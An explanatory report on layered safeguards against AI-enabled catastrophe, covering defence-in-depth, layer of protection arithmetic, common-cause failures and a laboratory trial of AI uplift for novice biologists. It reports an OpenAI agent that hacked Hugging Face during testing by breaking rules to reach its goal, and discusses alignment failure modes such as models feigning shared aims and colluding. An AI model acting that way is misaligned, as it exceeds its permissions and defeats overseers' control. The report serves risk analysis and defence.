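# How safeguards against AI-enabled catastrophe differ in biology, robotics, critical infrastructure and nuclear systems

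## What counts as a safeguard, and how can AI enter these four domains?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to mass harm by several routes. Someone might use an AI system while trying to make a pathogen. AI software might move a dangerous machine or break into the computers that run a power grid, and an AI tool in a military warning system might mislead the officers who rely on it. Each route is a pathway, a chain of steps from an intention or an error to large-scale harm. Barriers at many of these steps can stop the chain, reveal it or limit the damage, and a barrier that can do one of these on its own is called a safeguard layer. Examples include a DNA manufacturer's check on an order, the emergency stop on a factory robot, and a rule that a second person must approve a command.

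The AI systems of late 2026 are very capable but very uneven. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first among the flagship models listed in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but rated it bad at software engineering. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it poor at working out what its user wanted.

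### How large a harm is "catastrophic"?

"Catastrophic" here means mass casualties or worse, ranging from thousands of deaths from one connected chain of events to the collapse of whole societies and human extinction. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) uses a similar range, from mass casualties through destabilised states to threats to human survival. Other sources set quite different thresholds, mostly because they use them for different purposes.

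California's Senate Bill 53 (*California SB 53*, 2025, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA) requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, so its threshold determines what a company must disclose. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with that law. The company's own older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets a much higher bar for what it calls severe harm. That bar may change, since OpenAI is rewriting the policy, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The death toll in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), is higher still.

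| Source | Threshold in people | Threshold in money |
|---|---|---|
| California's law (AGORA) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion |
| OpenAI, preparedness framework (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion |

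In every row, meeting the threshold in either column is enough, which affects how to interpret estimates based on these definitions. California's thresholds work out at $20 million per person harmed and the survey's at $100,000 per death, so the survey's money threshold is about two hundred times lower relative to its human threshold than California's. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% over five years if organisations carry on as usual. Part of that estimate probably reflects extremely expensive events that kill few people, or damage to institutions, which the survey also counted. Saeri and colleagues caution that panellists may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the figures record beliefs rather than measured frequencies.

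The threshold for a catastrophe also affects whether a safeguard counts as successful. If an emergency response limits an outbreak to two hundred deaths, the event is still a catastrophe by California's definition but falls far below the survey's threshold.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth is the practice of placing several safeguard layers in a pathway so that one failure is not enough. Nuclear engineers worked the idea out most fully, and the standard account is the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Designers of early reactors began by putting physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. They came to see that the barriers needed protection too, and the result was a scheme of five levels:

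1. Cautious design and good construction, so that abnormal operation is rare.
2. Control and surveillance systems that catch a deviation early.
3. Safety systems that deal with accidents the designers foresaw.
4. Accident management, for severe conditions beyond those.
5. Emergency response outside the plant, once radioactive material has escaped.

Each level takes effect when the one before it fails. The agency's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the five levels.

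Several of the scheme's working rules carry over to other fields. Prevention takes priority over limiting damage, because a plant generally stops behaving predictably once it leaves its normal state. The levels should be independent, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next. Having several levels does not justify operating without one of them, even when the others look strong.

The IAEA group also separates the levels from what it calls prerequisites: cautious assumptions, quality assurance and a safety culture. Prerequisites strengthen every level but don't stop accidents by themselves. This distinction is useful for AI, where people use the word "safeguard" loosely. A filter that blocks a dangerous answer is a level of defence, while a staff training course or a published safety policy is a prerequisite.

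The reactor model has limits because it was developed for equipment faults and human mistakes, whereas an attacker looks for the weakest point. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, points out that designers have plenty of guidance on independent levels for reactor safety but none for reactor security, where the barriers are not independent of one another. How much protection several layers give depends on whether they are independent, and that calculation needs separate treatment.

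### Five kinds of layer

The reactor levels follow the order of events in an accident. That order differs between a laboratory, a robot and a missile force, so sorting layers by what they act on makes the three easier to compare.

**Limits on knowledge** keep dangerous methods away from people who would misuse them. A family does this when it keeps its burglar alarm code secret, and governments do it when they classify nuclear weapon designs. The weakness is that nobody can make information secret again once it gets out.

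**Limits on materials and access** prevent people who know a method from getting what they need to carry it out. A pharmacist who refuses to dispense a strong medicine without a prescription is applying such a limit, which works equally well however much the customer knows about pharmacology.

**Engineered physical limits** are properties of the equipment. A microwave oven, for example, cuts its power when the door opens. This works without anyone noticing a problem or making a decision, so persuasion can't override it.

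**Human authorisation** means that an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it, as when a bank requires a second signature on a large payment. Engineers call this having a human in the loop. The Federation of American Scientists thinks people often overrate this safeguard when AI supplies the advice. Under time pressure, operators tend to defer to a machine that seems more capable than they are (automation bias), but after a few visible errors they may start to ignore it. They also lose skills when the machine does the work every day. How much protection an approval gives therefore depends on the approver's time, competence and independent information.

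**Detection and response** form one layer. A smoke alarm can't protect a house if nobody is there to call the fire brigade. Gregoire makes the same point about nuclear sites, where detecting or slowing an intruder must be combined with a force that responds.

Layers can be procedures, sanctions and confidentiality rules as well as technical barriers, according to the IAEA definition that Fraunhofer's *Defence-in-Depth* reproduces. AI developers add some layers of their own, the model safeguards, which fall under several of the five headings. Training a model to refuse requests limits knowledge, checking accounts limits access, and monitoring use is a form of detection.

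### Three ways AI enters

Which of these layers matters depends heavily on the part AI plays in the pathway.

In the most familiar case, a person uses AI as a helper. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more the person achieves with AI than with other available tools. Good test results are weak evidence of uplift. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a high score on virology questions does not show that a model can help someone carry out harmful biological work. Uplift also depends on which other tools are used for comparison. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited use of the tools of 2021. California's law leaves out harm from information that is available in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Both baselines exclude today's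 rival models, so a developer cannot excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's. The uplift from a new model would often look smaller if it were measured against the tools people have in 2026, which include other AI models.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen. The model's refusal is one safeguard, but the person still has to get supplies and work in a laboratory. A DNA manufacturer that checks the order and the customer can stop the person whether the idea came from a chatbot, a journal or a colleague.

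AI can also act without authorisation when it runs as an agent, a system that takes actions over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that one of its autonomous AIs had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this as a model breaking rules to pursue an assigned goal. A filter that looks for malicious users does little to prevent this. The useful safeguards are narrow permissions, a properly isolated test environment, monitoring of the agent's actions and a reliable way to shut it off. The Federation of American Scientists compares such a system to an insider with valid credentials.

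The remaining possibility is AI installed inside the system at risk, where it may do damage even if there is no attacker and the AI follows its instructions. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning satellite system Oko reported an attack that was not happening, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, disregarded it. Oko predates modern AI, but an AI warning tool could be wrong in the same way. Protection against such an error depends on how well engineers tested the tool before installing it, whether other sensors can contradict it, and whether the officer has the time and authority to disbelieve it. Refusals and customer checks do not prevent this kind of error.

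Laws cover the three unevenly. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that gives expert-level help with weapons, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A warning tool that misled a properly supervised officer would seem to fit none of these, and the law also exempts lawful activity of the federal government.

These categories can overlap. A helper with broad permissions may begin to act on its own, and an installed system with poor oversight may become an unauthorised actor. Saeri and colleagues faced a similar problem when they distinguished people using AI as a weapon from AI with dangerous capabilities, which can cause harm through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. An AI that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly fits both categories.

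Still, the distinction changes how one should read the evidence about AI. The Federation of American Scientists describes a gap between capability and reliability in current models, which can solve a hard problem once and then fail on a closely related one. This inconsistency hinders a would-be attacker who cannot tell good advice from bad, but it is a hazard in a control room that has come to depend on the model. Better reliability would therefore reduce the danger in the control room while increasing the danger from the attacker.

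### Why compare these four domains?

An AI model's output is digital, so it can cause mass casualties in these domains only if something turns it into a physical effect. The Federation of American Scientists calls the place where this happens the "digital–physical frontier". Biology, robotics, critical infrastructure and nuclear systems each have this frontier in a different place, and the best places to interrupt the pathway to harm also differ.

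In biology, laboratory work is the step between an AI's output and a physical effect. Someone has to obtain materials, handle living things and fix what goes wrong, which takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Because the work is slow and requires purchases, suppliers and colleagues have a chance to notice it.

AI software that controls a robot affects the physical world as soon as the motors move. There may be no supplier or approver to stop a harmful command before the robot hits someone, so safety has to depend mostly on engineered limits on force and speed. But a single robot can injure only people within its reach, whereas a pathogen can spread by itself.

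In critical infrastructure, digital actions have physical effects through operational technology, the computers and controllers that run turbines, valves and pumps. To do physical harm, an intruder who can read a water company's email must still reach the controllers and drive the equipment past limits that engineers may have protected separately.

Nuclear systems have two crossings, a launch order and a stock of fissile material. With a launch order, the weapons already exist, and the danger is that someone gives the order on false information or without authority. The sequence may be very fast, and no one can undo the result. Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. OpenAI counts access to it, together with specialised equipment, among the significant physical barriers to building a weapon.

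An advance in AI therefore does not shorten all these pathways equally. Skill at finding software flaws, the field in which Astra reached OpenAI's highest level, can directly help an attacker reach a plant's controllers, but it does not give a novice hands-on laboratory practice or produce uranium.

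## Why would a catastrophe need several safeguards to fail, and when does multiplying the odds mislead?

With defence in depth, an attempt or an accident has to get past every layer in a pathway to cause harm. People often estimate the odds of this by multiplying. If each of four layers fails one time in ten, they conclude that all four fail together one time in ten thousand. The multiplication is correct under certain conditions, and safety engineers have decades of experience with those conditions and how often they fail to hold.

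### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of the argument comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error*, a short paper for doctors, Reason (2000) contrasted two ways of explaining an accident. In the "person approach", investigators look for the nurse or surgeon who forgot something or broke a rule. In the "system approach", which he preferred, they look at the conditions people worked under and the defences that should have caught the mistake.

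Reason drew those defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice stops some errors but lets others through its holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. The holes open, close and move. Some appear when a person makes a mistake on the day. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, the results of earlier decisions by designers and managers, which can go unnoticed for years.

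The model took about ten years to develop, with direct help from the engineer John Wreathall, according to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model and its critics. It is a picture and gives no way to calculate anything. The slices look unconnected because they are drawn apart, but a single bad management decision can open holes in several at once.

### Layer of protection analysis

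Engineers who design chemical plants and fuel depots have turned the same idea into arithmetic. Their method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), grew popular after the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) published a handbook on it in 2001. As AIChE's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers* explains, an analyst estimates how often the initiating cause occurs, how likely each independent layer is to fail and how severe the consequence would be, and combines the estimates by deliberately cautious rules. Leaving severity aside, the calculation is:

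frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

A layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not work when needed. Suppose a pump control fails once in ten years, and two layers that each fail one time in ten stand between that fault and a spill. The spill should then happen about once in 1,000 years. The analyst compares this figure with a target, as Chambers (2016) of the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory explains in a slide presentation. If spills would be too frequent, the company can add a layer, such as a safety instrumented system (a separate controller that brings the process to a safe state), and recalculate.

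Many useful safety measures do not qualify as layers. AIChE's *LOPA* requires a layer to be effective, meaning that it prevents the harm when it works as designed. The layer must also be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers' components, and auditable, so that someone can check the claim made for it.

The same safeguard can count as an independent layer against one cause of an accident but not against another. Beedle (2020), a process safety conference paper, gives the example of a vessel that can burst if it overfills. The level controller fails about 0.1 times a year, and operators running the vessel by hand at start-up make a mistake about 0.2 times a year. A high-level alarm, which fails one time in ten, takes its signal from the same controller, so it protects against the operators' mistakes but can't be counted as protection when the controller itself fails. About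 0.12 events a year get past the alarm (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1). An analyst who counted the alarm in both cases would get 0.03, a quarter of the right figure.

### A worked example

If a pathway has four layers of safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, a single attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

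Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from something that disables all four together, such as a power cut. This is a common-cause failure: one event or weakness that disables several layers at once. The simplest way to include it is the beta-factor model, which the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. Write p for the failure probability of one layer and β for the share of failures that have a common cause. The layers then fail together with probability βp, and each fails on its own with probability (1 − β)p:

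chance that all four fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)⁴ = 0.01 + 0.09⁴ ≈ 0.01

About 1 attempt in 100 now gets through, a hundred times as many as before, although each layer tested alone would still fail one time in ten. On average, 1,000 attempts would produce about ten successes.

| Number of layers | Attempts that get through if failures are independent | Attempts that get through if a tenth of failures share a cause |
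|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the right-hand column, nearly all the benefit comes from the second layer. Further layers of the same kind add almost nothing, because the term βp does not depend on the number of layers. Reducing the shared cause works much better. Cutting β from a tenth to a hundredth means four layers let through about 1 attempt in 900 instead of 1 in 100. A poor but unrelated layer can also help more than a good one that shares the others' weakness. With β still at a tenth, adding an unrelated fifth layer that works only half the time would reduce the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200.

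### Layers that fail together

Real safeguards often share weaknesses. Zio (2025) warns in a lecture at the Politecnico di Milano that dependent failures can defeat redundant barriers, and that leaving them out of the calculation leads to "gross underestimation of risk". His example of a common cause is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in the United States. He distinguishes this from cascading failure, in which one component breaks and its load shifts to the rest, as in the 2003 blackout across north-eastern North America. The beta-factor model covers common causes but not cascades, which need a model of how the load moves.

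In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England and the vapour exploded. Companies with similar tanks later sent safety studies to the British regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) covers 15 of them, seven in detail. Many of the studies failed to show that the layers of protection were independent. The same level gauge or programmable controller often seemed to serve more than one layer, and companies commonly expected operators to answer alarms while doing their ordinary work. Analysts usually gave alarm equipment and operators' responses a failure probability of 0.1, copied from a standard without supporting evidence.

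One company also multiplied its estimate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together cut the estimate to a tenth. The reviewers wanted both factors removed. The IAEA group classes training as a prerequisite rather than a layer.

The final frequencies in the 15 studies ranged from about 2 in 100 million a year to about 2 in 1,000 a year. The sites and fuels differed, but a difference of roughly a hundred-thousand-fold for one kind of accident suggests that the analysts' choices mattered greatly. Only one study tested how much its answer depended on an assumption. The industry standards written after the explosion, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, devote about forty pages to applying the method to a single event, a storage tank overflowing.

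Engineers can still multiply the odds, because they can estimate and reduce the dependence between safeguards. Watson and Edwards (1979) studied nuclear, aviation and chemical systems and found that shared failures came mainly from errors in design and maintenance, so designers at least know where to look. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Idaho National Laboratory and the US nuclear regulator estimate shared failures at American nuclear plants. They count the failure events in a group of similar components and calculate what fraction disabled two at once, three at once and so on.

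About 1.1% of motor-driven pumps' failures to start disable two pumps. This measure is not quite the same as β, but it suggests that the value of one tenth in the worked example is pessimistic for a well-run reactor. The share varies a lot between types of equipment. Ma and colleagues report that the starting estimates for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, are two to three times higher than the general average, while those for pumps are 40–70% lower. Environmental causes such as fire and debris are also two to three times more likely than the average cause to disable several components. Using one value of β for every kind of equipment will therefore make some of the answers badly wrong.

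If one digital control system drives several pieces of equipment, Ma and colleagues recommend modeling that link explicitly, because a percentage drawn from hardware failures does not describe it.

### An attacker chooses where to push

The reactor database has categories for component and design faults, environmental causes, and human errors such as poor maintenance, but none for sabotage. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to how often safeguards fail when someone is trying to defeat them.

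Intent changes the calculation because attackers can choose their route. Suppose there are three routes to the same harm, two with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt and one with a 1 in 100 chance. A random fault that is equally likely to start on any of them gets through about 1 time in 300. An informed attacker always uses the least protected route and gets through 1 time in 100.

Attackers can also keep trying. Multiplying four one-in-ten chances gives one in 10,000, but that figure is right only if a failure at any layer sends the attacker back to the beginning. An attacker who can retry a layer without losing earlier progress needs ten tries per layer on average, or about forty in total instead of 10,000.

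Still, an attacker who chooses a route has to pass every layer on it. A layer that lies on every route can therefore be more valuable than a stronger layer on only one. Detection and response can counter persistence. If a failed attempt is likely to alert someone who then shuts the attacker out, the attacker loses the accumulated progress, and simply multiplying the odds becomes more realistic again. The objection probably has most force where attempts take little time or money and can be made in private, as they can with software, and less where each attempt takes months and uses up supplies that are hard to replace.

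### Long chains of guesses

When there is no failure data, people fill in the formula with guesses. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts his reasoning. Trump had to get through six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is a little under 2%. By late March 2016 he had got through four of them. His chance should then have been 25% by the original figures, but on prediction markets it was 75%.

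The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main complaint, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The probability of each later stage should be conditional, meaning it assumes that every earlier stage has already happened. Even people who know this tend to adjust their estimates too little. Moderate probabilities also feel reasonable to most people, so someone who divides an event into enough stages can make almost anything look impossible.

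Estimates about safeguards can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and gets past any given layer 55% of the time, while the others do so 5% of the time. Tests on the whole group would show each layer failing one time in ten, and multiplying across four layers would give 1 in 10,000. But more than half of those who pass the first layer are skilled, so the chance of passing rises from 10% at the first layer to about 33% at the second, 52% at the third and 55% at the fourth. Multiplying these figures gives the correct odds, about 1 in 110. This can happen even if the layers share no components, because the dependence comes from the attackers.

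Chambers and colleagues found an industrial example in studies of the fuel depots. Several studies split an initiating event into components, gave each one an error probability and treated them as independent, which can produce unrealistically low frequencies. Some analysts also used the small number of staff on site to justify lowering more than one of the factors being multiplied.

The objection does not invalidate the multiplication rule. The probability that A, B and C all happen is always P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). An analyst therefore has to consider, at each layer, who or what is likely to have got that far, and leave out any stage that the pathway does not require. Refusing to multiply can also mislead. *The multi-stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses the opposite error of failing to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent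 events. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each will all succeed only about 35% of the time, which is lower than most people would expect.

### Several pathways to the same harm

LOPA assesses one cause and one consequence at a time, so a low risk estimate covers only one pathway. Ten separate pathways at 1 in 10,000 each give a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. This is easy to overlook. In one of the fuel-depot studies, Chambers and colleagues could not tell whether the company's risk target covered every risk a worker faced on the site or only one hazard at one tank.

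Each alternative pathway to catastrophe adds to the total probability, but a new independent safeguard that covers all of them divides that total. If the safeguard fails one time in ten, it offsets the effect of having ten equally likely pathways instead of one. The most likely pathway also usually accounts for most of the total. If nine pathways each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and one has a probability of 1 in 100, they add up to 1.09%, and almost all of that comes from the last one. It therefore makes sense to find and fix that pathway before worrying about how many others there are.

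*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many alternative routes to an event can make it look almost certain, just as listing many stages can make it look impossible. If five routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83% if they are independent, but could be as low as 30% if they all depend on the same rare opportunity. Shared causes therefore make it more likely that several safeguards fail together, but less likely that at least one of several routes succeeds.

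### Do AI alignment techniques fail independently?

AI developers also apply the layered argument to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and avoid causing harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the available techniques back one another up. In their extreme example, ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together 1 time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but 1 time in 10 if they always failed together. The second case is worse than relying on one technique that fails 1 time in 100.

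Dung and Mai took seven techniques and seven "failure modes", conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They then argued from the literature, case by case, whether each condition threatens each technique. They ran no experiments. The conditions are:

- Developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety, which Dung and Mai call the safety tax.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
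- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- A model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The least expensive techniques share the most conditions under which they could fail. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and a variant uses ratings from another AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The variant with AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same six conditions, which are all of them except the safety tax. Training on human ratings is vulnerable to five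 of those six, because it involves no second AI with which the model could collude. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard training process that all three techniques rely on, and they conclude that depending on these techniques alone is risky.

Two other techniques complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but would fail if the two colluded. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It is vulnerable to early deception but not to collusion. Together the two techniques cover almost all the conditions, but both are vulnerable to dangerous behaviour in new situations, like all but one of the seven techniques. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

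The remaining two approaches have few weaknesses in theory but a high safety tax. "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do and uses the results to train a stronger one.

Dung and Mai call their study exploratory, and its details are not firm. Their summary table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, for instance, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The larger limitation is that the table's only entries are yes, no and unclear. A shared vulnerability to deception is a reason to worry that two techniques would fail together, but the table doesn't show how often they would, so nobody could calculate a value of β from it.

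The method of listing the conditions that could defeat each layer, then looking for any that appear more than once, also works for physical safeguards with little change. The finding carries over less well. The cheap techniques overlap because they all adjust the same neural network in similar ways, but a relief valve or a DNA supplier's check on a customer does not depend on a model's training. Dung and Mai did not analyse monitoring, safety evaluations or wider governance, but they consider these promising because they differ from training techniques. The safety tax, though, applies to valves as much as to models, because an organisation short of money may neglect several layers at once.

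### What has to be measured

The layered argument is better for showing that adding safeguards reduces risk than for estimating the odds of a catastrophe. If a new layer stops some of the attempts that the others would miss, and nobody relaxes the others because of it, a catastrophe becomes less likely. Even in the pessimistic version of the worked example, four layers let through a tenth as many attempts as one layer. The objections can change the size of the benefit by a factor of a hundred or more.

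To estimate the probability of a pathway reliably, an analyst needs to know how often people or faults set it off and how often each layer fails in realistic conditions, including against a capable opponent. The analyst also needs to know how often each layer fails when the earlier ones have already failed. That is much harder to find out, and testing the layers one at a time does not reveal it. If a layer passes 29 tests in a row, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that it fails no more than one time in ten. Doing this for four layers takes 116 tests, and multiplying the four limits gives 1 in 10,000, but only on the assumption that the layers fail independently. Showing directly that the four together fail no more than 1 time in 10,000, without that assumption, would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

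Even the nuclear industry, with its long records, finds this difficult. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at American plants from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves analysts with less data for their estimates, and they may need a new method. Pathways that involve AI have no comparable history, so an estimate for one of them should be a range, stated with its assumption about shared causes. In the worked example, raising β from 1% to 10% changes the answer from about 1 attempt in 900 to 1 in 100.

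## What stands between an AI user and a biological attack?

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) divides the path to a biological attack into a planning phase and a physical phase. The planning phase covers choosing an aim, gathering information and sometimes designing a pathogen on a computer. The physical phase covers obtaining materials, handling them in a laboratory and releasing the pathogen. Chatbots help mostly with planning, while the older safeguards mostly apply to the physical phase or to the outbreak that would follow.

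| Layer | What it does | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Refuse or filter dangerous requests | AI developers |
| Laboratory skill | Makes a written plan hard to carry out | Nobody |
| Control of samples and equipment | Limits who may hold dangerous pathogens and toxins | Governments and registered laboratories |
| Synthesis screening | Checks what DNA and RNA people order, and who they are | Manufacturers and makers of screening software |
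| Disease surveillance | Reveals an outbreak early | Public health agencies |
| Medical countermeasures | Prevent or treat the illness | Drug companies, hospitals and governments |
| Attribution | Traces an attack to its source | Forensic laboratories, police and intelligence services |

Developers can enforce model safeguards only on models they still control, which excludes open-weight models. Batalis regards these safeguards as one tool among many.

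### Laboratory skill

Tacit knowledge in a biology laboratory includes knowing how to keep a culture free of contamination and how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Someone who lacks this knowledge can have correct instructions and still fail without understanding why.

Nobody runs this layer, so no agency can inspect it or strengthen it after a near miss. It would therefore fail the audit requirement of layer of protection analysis. It also does little to stop trained people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) notes that a lone novice lacks practical skill, but an organised group can pool its members' skills.

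Most early studies of AI's effect on biological skill looked only at written plans and answers. Chan and colleagues summarise two of them. An OpenAI experiment with 100 participants found at most a mild gain from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant, and an exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans made with and without AI. Later models helped much more with work on a computer. In a 2026 study of eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but neither this study nor the earlier ones required participants to keep cells alive.

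### A trial in a physical laboratory

The best evidence on the skill layer comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and all with little or no laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so the trial measured the skill layer without that safeguard.

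The participants worked on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a harmless substitute that cannot replicate on its own, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, which ran the trial.

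| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Core completion that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The small difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% probability of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

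Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced a novice's chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, although the analysis gave an 85.5% probability that it helped. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of participants completed the step with AI than without it. The AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

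Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Across both groups, 9 of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, or about 1 in 17. That would make lack of skill a moderately good layer of protection, somewhat better than the alarm that safety engineers assume will fail one time in ten. However, the figure does not transfer directly to a real attack. The researchers made success easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks, and not asking anyone to join the tasks into a single project. But they also made it harder by having participants work alone and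 stop after eight weeks, which a real group would not have to do.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) doubted that the low completion rate confirmed tacit knowledge as an effective safeguard, and went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

A reanalysis focused on a part of the DNA task that requires no manual skill, choosing which of the supplied pieces to join and how. In the original analysis, 56 AI users had asked for the correct materials but only 12 succeeded, so lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had asked for a mix of right and wrong pieces, and according to the notebooks, only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather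 than 21% (12 of 56), and the models' incorrect advice was part of the reason for the failures.

The 41% success rate is probably too high for novices in general, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory, just as attackers who pass one layer tend to be more skilled. Even so, 17 of the 29 failed despite having a workable plan, so better advice would not have removed the practical barrier.

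Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. According to another analysis, cited by Chan and colleagues, people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier, and current models can guide a user accurately through advanced virology work. If poor advice caused many of the failures in 2025, repeating the trial with newer models would probably show more uplift. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the size of the change is unknown. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

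Automation could also make lack of skill less of a barrier. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system, directed by AI agents, that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. A novice with access to such a system would need less dexterity. Chan and colleagues therefore want a person to authorise safety-critical steps in automated laboratories, which would replace some of the protection that lack of skill now provides by accident.

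### Control of samples and equipment

Governments also restrict who may keep the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates their possession, use and transfer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs the program jointly with the agriculture department's animal and plant health service. Every organisation that holds a listed pathogen or toxin must register, regardless of who funds its work.

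That universal reach is unusual. Several other American mechanisms that Batalis lists apply only to federally funded researchers, including committees that review genetic experiments and assessments of research that might make a pathogen more dangerous. The main federal manual on laboratory safety is guidance rather than regulation.

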